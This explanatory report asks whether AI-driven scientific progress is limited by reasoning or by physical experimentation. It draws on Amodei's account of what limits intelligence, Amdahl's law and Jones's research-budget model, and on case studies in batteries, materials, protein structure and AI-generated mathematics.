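# Is AI-driven scientific progress limited by information or by physical access to the world?

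## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers read, calculate and form hypotheses, and they also prepare samples, run instruments and wait for results. Artificial intelligence is rapidly reducing the effort needed for the thinking, but AI developers, economists and laboratory scientists disagree about how much this will speed up science as a whole. They disagree mostly about how far progress depends on measuring, making and testing things in the physical world.

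Suppose an AI system proposes a thousand plausible battery materials in an afternoon, and a laboratory can make ten a week. Working through the list would take a hundred weeks, nearly two years. A system that wrote the list in a minute would save only an afternoon, and one that proposed two thousand materials would double the backlog. Ranking the materials could save much more time. If exactly one of the thousand is any good and the laboratory takes them in random order, finding it will take about fifty weeks on average. If the system ranks that material among the first fifty, finding it will take at most five weeks. The AI's reasoning therefore speeds up the search mainly by improving the choice of what to make, and even a perfect ranking can't make the search shorter than the time the first batch takes.

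The numbers are invented, though ten a week is about right. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, produced 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, or about fifteen a week, by the amended count in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The cut from many candidates to few can be far steeper than a thousand to ten. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) started from 4.4 million crystal structures that existed only as computer predictions. A scoring model and a series of filters cut these to about 500, a language model and human experts cut the 500 to 80, and the team put 24 in the furnace, twelve at a time. Eight of the 24 stuck to their crucibles. The team could analyse the other sixteen, and seven were the intended compound. The laboratory work took three days. The team acknowledges that many of the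 successes were not new compounds. The experiment tested only whether a laboratory could make the compounds, which had not been picked for use in batteries.

### What "information" covers

In this report, information means only what anyone can read, compute or infer without taking a new physical measurement. Physical access means the ability to measure, handle or build things in the world through experiments, instruments, materials, trials and factories.

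Everyday speech uses "information" more loosely, for three different things. Reasoning is working out what follows from what one already knows. Recorded knowledge is the papers, databases and old test results that reasoning can draw on. A new measurement is a fact that nobody had until a person or machine collected it. AI makes reasoning and searching the record easier, but it can't supply a new measurement without physical access. New measurements are easily confused with recorded knowledge because they become part of it as soon as somebody writes them down.

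A battery study used all three. To find out how long a new cell will last, engineers charge and discharge it until its capacity has dropped by a set amount, which can take years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried to predict the lifetimes of 123 large industrial cells early. Their recorded knowledge was public data on much smaller cells of other designs, and their new measurements came from the first 50 charging cycles on 51% of the large cells. For the reasoning, they used a physics-based model and several statistical ones to connect the two. The predicted lifetimes were off by 7.2% on average. The team estimates that its method needs 33 days to evaluate the whole set, compared with 1,333 days for conventional testing.

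That is a big saving, but it still requires physical work, since somebody must build and run half of the cells. The 7.2% error figure also depends on the slow method, because the team could calculate it only by checking against full life tests from five years of industrial development. Farasis, a battery company, funded the study, according to the University of Michigan's *‘Discovery learning’ AI tool predicts battery cycle life*, and several of the researchers work there.

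Some fields hardly need physical access. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that in pure mathematics the problem, the attempted proof and the check can all exist entirely on a computer. He cites the 722 manuscripts that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026, which a single unreleased model produced after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems. Some of those results may contain errors, and mathematicians now have to review them, so even in mathematics producing a candidate result is quicker than establishing that it is right. For this reason DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates "candidate knowledge" from "trusted knowledge". In his hypothetical search for a material that survives extreme conditions, simulation narrows ten thousand compositions to forty, the program chooses six for synthesis, and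 the instrument schedule has room for two.

### Amodei's account of what limits intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, is a useful attempt to sort out the obstacles. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops and sells AI systems, and he describes his predictions as guesses.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can do. It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies of it, together or on separate tasks, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials and give directions to people. Amodei therefore thinks of it in biology as a "virtual biologist" rather than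 a tool for analysing data. He repeated the definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined differently, as AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do, at a competitive cost.

Amodei rejects two predictions about powerful AI. The first is that it would solve every scientific and engineering problem and transform the world within seconds or days. He argues that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, even for geniuses. The second is that it would add very little, because real-world data or social factors already limit progress. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make drastically faster progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and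 the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the second possibility, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

If both extremes are wrong, the effect must vary from task to task, and Amodei adapts a term from economics to describe this. The marginal return to intelligence is how much faster or better a task goes when someone applies more or better reasoning and everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gets little from hiring more pilots. The return can be high when choosing which crystals to make. Prein and colleagues picked nine candidates with an early scoring model that considered only chemical composition, and made none of them. Their final model also considered crystal structure, and with it they made seven out of sixteen. The samples are small, but this is the kind of gain we would expect from better judgement.

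Amodei lists five factors that limit intelligence or have to accompany it. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments on them have to wait. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help them much. The third is intrinsic complexity. When three bodies pull on one another by gravity, small errors compound so fast that an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include habits, the behaviour of governments, and laws such as those on clinical trials. The fifth is physical laws. For example, a computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase one bit, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

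These obstacles are of different kinds. More laboratories would ease a shortage of data but would not make cells divide faster. A missing permit stops physical work even though it is not a physical limit.

Amodei also expects many of these limits to soften. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, and AI might help to build the bigger accelerator or improve the clinical trial system. He expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can do at first. Over time, he thinks, it will be used to get around them, although some will never disappear and physical laws are absolute. He gives no dates, and says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. His examples suggest that it won't be quick everywhere, because getting around a physical limit often begins with more physical work. Somebody has to build the accelerator, and researchers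 have to compare cells in a dish with live animals before they can trust the cells as a substitute.

### Elapsed time and throughput

Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a piece of research to its result. Throughput is the number of experiments or units a laboratory completes in a given period. Throughput can rise a great deal while elapsed time stays the same.

If a battery test runs for 100 days, a laboratory with one test station gets one result every 100 days. With fifty stations it gets fifty results in that time, though the first still arrives on day 100. The extra stations are a large gain if the fifty designs are independent. But if each design depends on the result of the previous test, and the project needs three rounds, the answer takes 300 days however many stations the laboratory has.

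If *n* tests run side by side, each takes *t* days, and *r* rounds must follow one another, then throughput is *n*/*t* and elapsed time is *r* × *t*. More machines raise *n*. Better reasoning can lower *r*, because one well-chosen experiment may replace several. To lower *t*, engineers must change the measurement itself or predict its result well enough to stop early, which is what Zhang and colleagues were after. Amodei accepts that elapsed time has a lower limit, because experiments have a certain "latency" and researchers must repeat them some irreducible number of times, even if they can run a massive number in parallel.

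A claimed speed-up is easier to judge when we know whether it refers to elapsed time or throughput. *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery* (2025) describes ChatBattery, a system in which a language model works with human experts. The team went from first hypothesis to three tested cathode materials (the cathode is a battery's positive electrode) within a few months. It says this typically takes several years, so the claimed speed-up is in elapsed time. The throughput is far below A-Lab's fifteen compounds a week, but A-Lab's figure counts compounds made, without testing them in batteries.

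### Discovery, output and GDP

Forecasts about AI and science often mix three outcomes. Faster discovery means researchers reach reliable results sooner. More physical output means mines, factories and power stations produce more things. Higher GDP (gross domestic product) means the total market value of the final goods and services an economy produces is higher after inflation.

Any of these can happen without much of the others. If a laboratory finds a better cathode next month instead of in five years, discovery has sped up, but nobody has an extra battery until a company builds a plant. A company can also double its battery output using twenty-year-old chemistry. If batteries account for 1% of spending, doubling their output adds only about 1% to GDP. If they become so cheap that their share of spending shrinks, the next doubling adds less.

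The best-known numbers in the debate measure different things. Amodei's forecast for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, is about discovery. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, forecasts physical output, which he thinks a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. He declines to convert this into GDP because goods would become so cheap that the prices used in any conversion would lose their meaning. He also criticises a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will contribute about 1% to US GDP over a decade, which by Binder's account more or less freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. Comparing the three numbers settles very little, since they also rest on different assumptions about what AI can do.

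### The main positions

DeBardeleben holds that once machines reason cheaply, the scarce things in science will be good questions, physical access, validated claims and people accountable for decisions. Smit and Garcia, in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (2026), think that data are too scarce and synthesis too complex for AI to deliver real materials without deep chemical insight. The think tank IFP expects real-world testing to become the key bottleneck in materials, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. It wants the US government to expand automated laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *Embodied Science* (2026) similarly holds that AI systems cannot complete the loop of discovery by reasoning alone and need a way to act on the material world.

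In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints will limit it more than Amodei allows. Amodei expects the limits to hold at first and then gradually give way. Binder goes furthest on physical limits, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that automated factories would then build more factories and robots in a feedback loop, the "industrial explosion" of his title. He could be right about factories even if DeBardeleben is right about laboratories, because Binder's calculation assumes no new science.

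## What reasoning can learn from evidence that already exists

The strongest case for reasoning begins with evidence that scientists have collected but not fully used. If old measurements and published papers already contain the answer to a question, a good enough reasoner can find it without a laboratory. If they contain only part of it, the reasoner should still need fewer new observations than a person would.

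### The case that scientists waste data

The best-known version of this argument is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are a thousand times as common as they are here. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so every flicker carries one bit. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and people spend years working out what it could mean. More batches follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. They have inferred much of the physics of another universe from what amounts to a few frames of film, and the senders, who are not very intelligent, never suspect it.

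Yudkowsky thinks human scientists are more like the senders. He concludes that even Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently, and that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity by the third frame. He claims only that it would be considering the theory by then, perhaps as less likely than Newton's, not that it would know the theory was right.

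Yudkowsky accepts that the available evidence limits what reasoning can learn. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability remaining across all theories. Even so, twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one theory from a million, provided each bit is new and correlated with the thing one wants to know. His standard of perfect efficiency, Solomonoff induction, also takes infinite computing power, because it requires a reasoner to try every theory a computer could express. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no real machine will come close to that standard.

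We can't learn from a story how much evidence scientists waste in practice, because its author decides what the characters infer. Mathematics has some real cases. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions, and Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The claim was embarrassing, but the search was useful because people were still treating the problems as open.

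According to Scientific American, the key step in a later result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. Both papers had been available for years before anyone combined their ideas in this way.

### When more computation changes nothing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where this kind of gain stops. For two rival theories, A and B, it says:

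odds on A after a result = odds on A before it × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

Particle physics is Amodei's example of a field with plenty of theories and too few results. Suppose theory A adds one very heavy particle to those already known, and theory B does not. No existing collider has enough energy to make the particle, and it has no detectable effect on anything physicists have measured. Every existing result is then equally probable under both theories, so the fraction is 1 and no amount of computation changes the odds.

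Now suppose physicists build a larger collider, in which a certain signal has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. If the signal appears, the odds on A rise ninefold, and someone who began at even odds should be 90% confident in A. If it doesn't appear, the odds on A fall to a ninth of what they were. More reasoning about the old data could not have produced either change.

Reasoning still matters here, because somebody has to choose the experiment. A test with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. On average, the collider test moves the logarithm of the odds about 88 times as far as this weak test does. A reasoner that reliably picked the stronger test would save a great deal of laboratory time without supplying any evidence itself.

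The rule also assumes that the reasoner has worked out what each theory predicts, which can take years. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounted for the difference. The measurement already favoured his theory, but nobody knew this until he did the calculation. Faster calculation could reveal more cases where two theories disagree about something already measured.

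Yudkowsky's story follows the same rule. The cleverest people on Earth work on the message for years and narrow their theories of it to two. The first 128 bits of the second batch, about two minutes of flickering, rule one of them out. Later the humans read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders did, but the senders still had to run the experiments.

Existing evidence often fits more than one explanation of cause and effect. Suppose patients with a certain disease have high levels of a certain protein. The protein may cause the disease, or the disease may raise the protein, and patient records can fit both explanations equally well. Blocking the protein would help show which is right. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that larger AI models may never be enough for scientific discovery, because static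 data show which things occur together, while scientists need to know what happens when someone deliberately disturbs a system.

This goes too far if it means the whole scientific record, which includes many reports of interventions that a model can learn from. The argument holds for interventions that nobody has tried and that no reliable causal model covers. According to *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026), Amodei is more hopeful and expects current AI designs, made large enough, to master the causal mechanisms of biology by observing enough biological data. The two positions may be closer than they look, since "enough" data could include many experiments that nobody has done yet.

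There is a little direct evidence that reasoning from existing evidence eventually yields less. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system extended a network of scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and finding new connections, but the new concepts were no longer getting further from its starting point. This is only one system, and distance within a network of concepts is only a rough guide to scientific value. Still, the result suggests that at some point a new measurement becomes more useful than further reasoning.

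Missing data may not be the only limit on particle physics, either. Duraisamy thinks the bottleneck has moved towards managing complexity, because instruments such as the Large Hadron Collider produce petabytes of data and people struggle to keep track of all the possible hypotheses. He and Amodei could both be right. Better analysis might find a faint signal in recorded collisions, but it can't find a particle that those collisions didn't have enough energy to make.

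Chaotic systems, such as Amodei's three bodies pulling on one another, impose a different limit because small errors in measuring their starting conditions grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend it only to twenty, whereas a single good experiment can settle a dispute between two theories. Once the forecaster has the right theory and an accurate calculation, more reasoning can't extend the forecast, because it can't make the starting measurements more precise.

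Duraisamy also draws on the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that, for some processes, nobody can learn the outcome without going through every step. Wolfram believes that such processes also contain pockets of regularity where prediction works, and Duraisamy thinks scientists must usually find these pockets by experiment. Duraisamy also cites Gödel's proof that formal systems leave some mathematical truths unprovable, but this supports his case less, since a laboratory experiment wouldn't prove those truths either.

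### Mathematics, where the whole loop runs in a computer

These limits mostly don't apply to mathematics. Unless the axioms leave a question open, its answer already follows from what mathematicians accept, so the field gives an early look at what happens when reasoning becomes abundant.

One example is the degree-diameter problem, which is to find the largest number of points a network can have when no point has more than a set number of links and every point can be reached from every other within a set number of steps. With three links and two steps, the answer is ten. For most larger combinations the answer is unknown, and a community-run table lists the largest known network for each of 126 combinations. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's update log for 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the 126 combinations.

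A computer can check a claimed record exactly, by counting links and steps, and feed the result into the next attempt. DeBardeleben notes that the burst coincides with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but he warns that earlier reporting was incomplete and that the count doesn't show AI caused the rise. Finding a larger network doesn't prove that it is the largest possible, so a new record often leaves the underlying question open.

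OpenAI released a much broader set of results in October 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, about 9% of those it gave its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

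One of the most striking papers is a 199-page one on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on the line where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. This result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

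About 42% of the results in the collection come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Leech and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in code, but not that the code states the original problem correctly. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the code did so for the collection. They are less worried about the zeta result because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

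That leaves more than two hundred results without a machine-checked proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Other results could also fail if a paper they rely on is wrong. For example, a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two unconfirmed results from the same release.

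Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Even specialists can find the papers hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague understood so little of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

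This backlog may not last, because checking a proof is also reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 11 days, and in November its researchers said the job now took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. The startup Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. It reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable.

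DeBardeleben considers the objection to his own argument that if AI makes reasoning easier, it should make validation easier too, and so shrink the gap between candidate knowledge and trusted knowledge. He replies that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". Machines can in principle close much of the gap themselves in mathematics, where no measurements are needed, but not for a claim about a new drug or alloy.

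On the evidence so far, faster mathematics has not yet sped up discovery in other fields, and its effect on them remains a forecast. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would find practical uses if people came to understand them, and he thinks that asking for uses now misunderstands how mathematics progresses.

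### How prediction saves experiments

In most sciences, reasoning can at best reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate materials, 100 of them work, and a laboratory can test 200. If it picks at random, it should find about two that work. A model that flags 80% of the working candidates and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 that work and 495 that don't, or 575 in all. If the laboratory tests 200 of these at random, it should find about 28 that work.

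That is fourteen times as many, even though the model is wrong about most of what it flags. The table shows how the result changes with a different model or list of candidates.

| How the laboratory chooses | Candidates flagged | Working candidates found in up to 200 tests | Average tests to the first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | none | 2 | 99 |
| Model with 5% false alarms | 575 | 28 | 7 |
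| Model with 1% false alarms | 179 | 80 | 2 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Model with 5% false alarms, list of 100,000 with the same 100 working | 5,075 | 3 | 63 |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the good candidates the model misses. If the model caught all 100 working candidates but still had a 5% false-alarm rate, the laboratory would find about 34 of them instead of 28. Bad candidates are so much more common than good ones that even a low false-alarm rate leaves the list mostly bad.

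Even a perfect model gives only one success per test. If one candidate in a hundred works, perfect prediction can improve on random choice by at most a factor of a hundred. The better a laboratory already is at choosing candidates, the less it can gain. Prein and colleagues already succeeded seven times out of sixteen, so perfect selection would have little more than doubled their success rate.

Anandkumar, a computer scientist who develops AI for simulating physics, compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack. She argues that an AI that only makes the haystack bigger doesn't help, because testing ideas is the real bottleneck. The last row of the table illustrates this danger. Making the list ten times as long without adding good candidates removes nearly all the benefit of the model. A longer list may also contain more good candidates, in which case the loss is smaller.

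The arithmetic assumes that the model's mistakes are scattered. DeBardeleben points out that the projects in a portfolio can all look plausible yet rest on the same mistaken assumption. A model that has learned from one family of materials may miss a class of good candidates, and the laboratory would never find out, because it tests only what the model flags. He recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest. In the example, that might mean using twenty of the 200 tests on candidates the model rejected, which would yield about three fewer successes.

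### AlphaFold and the measurements behind it

AlphaFold is the most successful case of prediction replacing measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids fully determines the shape, but a typical chain could fold in far too many ways for a computer to try them all. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to predict the shape from the sequence almost as accurately as experiments do. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and over 3.3 million scientists have used them, according to Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

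In rough outline, the system searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on structures scientists had already measured turns these clues into a three-dimensional structure.

Those measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and held about 180,000 structures when the developers published their method in 2021. Duraisamy notes that determining a single protein structure with X-rays may take months and cost thousands of dollars. Even at one month per structure, the archive represents about 15,000 years of experimental work, which laboratories worldwide did in parallel over five decades. AlphaFold drew on that work to predict about a thousand structures for every one measured.

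AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky's view because the archive contained far more than anyone had extracted from it, but it also supports people who stress physical access, because without the archive there would have been nothing to learn from. The practical question for another field is whether it has a similar archive, with many thousands of measurements of the same kind, in a common format, open to anyone. In Duraisamy's view, many scientific fields have only sparse, expensive data and imperfect simulators.

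Protein design works in the opposite direction, from a desired function to a sequence. The biochemist David Baker and his team adapted an AI method from image generation to propose proteins that will bind to a chosen target, such as a site on a virus. According to Manyika, the share that bound in laboratory tests was orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. As in the screening example, researchers still have to make and test the proteins, but they need far fewer attempts for each success.

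Credit is harder to divide when the earlier measurements belong to a particular group. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude helped. But if the group is right, any measure of the speed of AI-driven discovery that uses this case should include those four years.

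### Predicted crystals and simulated experiments

Materials science has no archive of what laboratories can make that is comparable to the Protein Data Bank. In November 2023 DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals would be stable. It proposed 2.2 million structures and listed about 380,000 as the most stable. The system learned from existing databases, proposed new crystals, checked their energies with quantum-mechanical calculations and learned from the results. This loop ran inside a computer, as in mathematics, but the calculations only approximated nature. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

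The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They thought the methods were promising but needed more expertise in crystallography and synthesis. Their criticism applies to the 2023 list, and selection methods have improved since. But a low calculated energy only suggests that a crystal would be stable once made, and chemists still have to work out how to make it and what it would be good for.

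Anandkumar thinks AI's most transformative contribution to science will be to reduce the need for experiments. She argues that this requires AI to simulate physics in detail at every scale, and that abstract reasoning in text won't be enough. One of her methods is the neural operator. A conventional simulation of air flowing over a wing divides space into a grid of small cells and solves the equations of motion in each cell, moment by moment. A neural operator learns from many such solutions to go directly from the starting conditions to the result, and it isn't tied to one grid. Once trained, it runs much faster than a conventional simulation, so an engineer can try many more wing designs before building one.

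Her proposal goes beyond ranking a list. A good enough simulation could answer some questions outright, so the limit of one success per test would no longer apply to them. This is most plausible where scientists already know the governing equations and mainly lack the computing power to solve them, as with air flow, and much less plausible for a living cell, where many relevant quantities are still unmeasured. A network that learns from a simulator will reproduce the simulator's mistakes, and Duraisamy warns that simulators have their own biases. Manyika, who is enthusiastic about AI in science, counts simulated breakthroughs that failed to match reality among the field's disappointments.

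Scientists can find such mistakes only by comparing the simulation with the world, as Zhang and colleagues did with their battery predictions. The comparison also has to cover the conditions that matter, because a simulation that agrees with experiments at room temperature may fail at a thousand degrees. DeBardeleben expects both new measurements and well-kept old ones to become more valuable as scientists simulate more, because measurements show where the simulations are reliable.

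## How one slow step limits the speed of research

Good predictions can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but researchers still have to wait for the rest. How much AI speeds up the project depends on how much of the time they previously spent thinking.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking followed by six years of physical work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks. The project still takes just over six years, so it goes only about 1.7 times faster overall. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save another 13 days.

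If somebody also halves the physical time, the project takes just over three years and the speed-up is about 3.3.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much a program gains from extra processors:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*]

Here *f* is the share of the original time taken by the steps that get faster, and *S* is how many times faster they get. In the example, *f* is 0.4 and *S* is 100. However large *S* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is about 1.67 when *f* is 0.4.

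Faster thinking also makes faster experiments more valuable. Before AI, halving the time spent on physical work would have cut the project from ten years to seven, making it 1.4 times as fast. Once the thinking takes two weeks, the same improvement makes the project twice as fast.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), which discusses computer chips, points out that the law assumes a fixed split between the part that gets faster and the part that doesn't. In research the split can change. If better reasoning halves the number of experimental rounds, the six years of experiments become three, and the project reaches the speed-up of 3.3 without faster laboratory equipment. People who accept Amdahl's law can therefore still disagree about AI's effect on research, depending on whether they expect AI to shorten those six years.

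The example may also overstate the speedup, because scientists often think while an experiment is running. If two of the four years of thinking overlap with the physical work, the project takes eight years to begin with, and even instant thinking makes it only 1.3 times as fast.

### Jones's model of a research budget

Amdahl's law deals only with time, but a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it on experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, accounts for this in a model meant to quantify Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". He treats research as a large set of tasks and calculates how fast a field can progress if a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them in the best way. That rate depends on three quantities.

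The share of tasks that machines do is γ (gamma). "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.

*C* is the machines' cost advantage over people at those tasks. If a dollar spent on machines gets 100 times as much done as a dollar spent on wages, *C* is 100. A laboratory would not use a machine that was worse value than a person, so *C* is at least 1.

In Jones's model, the parameter θ (theta) represents the strength of bottlenecks and determines how the results of separate tasks combine into progress. Jones sets θ below zero, which gives the worst task more influence than it would have in an ordinary average, where excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. The lower θ is, the more influence the worst task has. At θ = −1, the results combine as a harmonic mean. If half the tasks have an output of 1 and the other half have unlimited output, their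 harmonic mean is only 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the combined result approaches the output of the worst task.

Jones's Proposition 1 gives the fastest progress that a given budget can buy. We can divide this by the progress the same budget would buy at *C* = 1, when machines are no better value than people. The budget, the wage and the current state of knowledge all cancel, leaving:

speed-up = [(1 − γ) + γ*C*^(θ/(1−θ))]^((1−θ)/θ)

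At θ = −1 this simplifies to 1 ÷ [(1 − γ) + γ/√*C*]². If machines do half the tasks with a hundredfold cost advantage, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, and the speed-up is about 3.3. Jones does not print this ratio, so the figures in the table were calculated for this report from his proposition.

| Share of tasks machines do (γ) | Cost advantage (*C*) | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −0.5) | θ = −1 | Extreme bottlenecks (θ → −∞) |
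|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | unlimited | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 39 | 28 | 9.2 |
| 90% | unlimited | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The last column again follows Amdahl's law, but with shares of tasks instead of shares of time. When half the tasks become free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half and do twice as much of them, which is the entire gain if bottlenecks are extreme.

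At θ = −1 the gain is 4 because two effects combine. If the laboratory kept spending the same amount on every task, unlimited output on half of them would double progress, as in the harmonic mean above. Moving the money from those tasks to the remaining ones doubles it again. Jones links Amdahl's law to θ = −1, which is correct if the laboratory doesn't move any money. If it does, the formula matches Amdahl's law only as θ approaches −∞.

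### What Jones finds

Jones's own estimates start from research as it is now. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so he assigns the remaining third to machines. Most of his examples use θ = −1.

If every machine now used in research became infinitely productive and people kept their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building. If AI did only half of the tasks that people don't do, and became infinitely good at those, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

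AI can also take over tasks that people do now. Jones supposes that people currently do half of all research tasks. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of these, progress could be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be up to 225 times as fast.

The figure of 225 also depends heavily on laboratory equipment improving without limit. If half of today's machine tasks instead belong to equipment that never improves, as in the 1.44 example, his model gives a speed-up of about 18. Even if AI took over every human task, the unchanged equipment would limit the speed-up to 36. The figures of 18 and 36 are calculated from his model and don't appear in his paper.

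Jones also asks what it would take to make progress ten times as fast, his threshold for "transformative" AI. At θ = −1, this would be impossible unless machines took over about half of the tasks people do now. If they took over 60%, they would need to be roughly 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, only about ten times. The range of tasks machines can do therefore matters more than how well they do a few of them. Jones concludes that even millions of AI geniuses in a data centre would not reach the threshold if people have to do more than half of their present tasks away from a computer.

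These figures are all for the initial jump in progress for a given budget. Jones expects later gains to be smaller in areas such as computer chips, where each further improvement has become harder to find.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on θ. With 90% of tasks free, changing θ from −1 to −0.5 raises the speed-up in the table from 100 to 1,000.

Jones's best evidence comes from his earlier study, with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. However, they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, while the model uses it to predict what happens when machines improve. Jones says the same principles apply. They may, but a weak colleague and a slow experiment could hold a project back in different ways.

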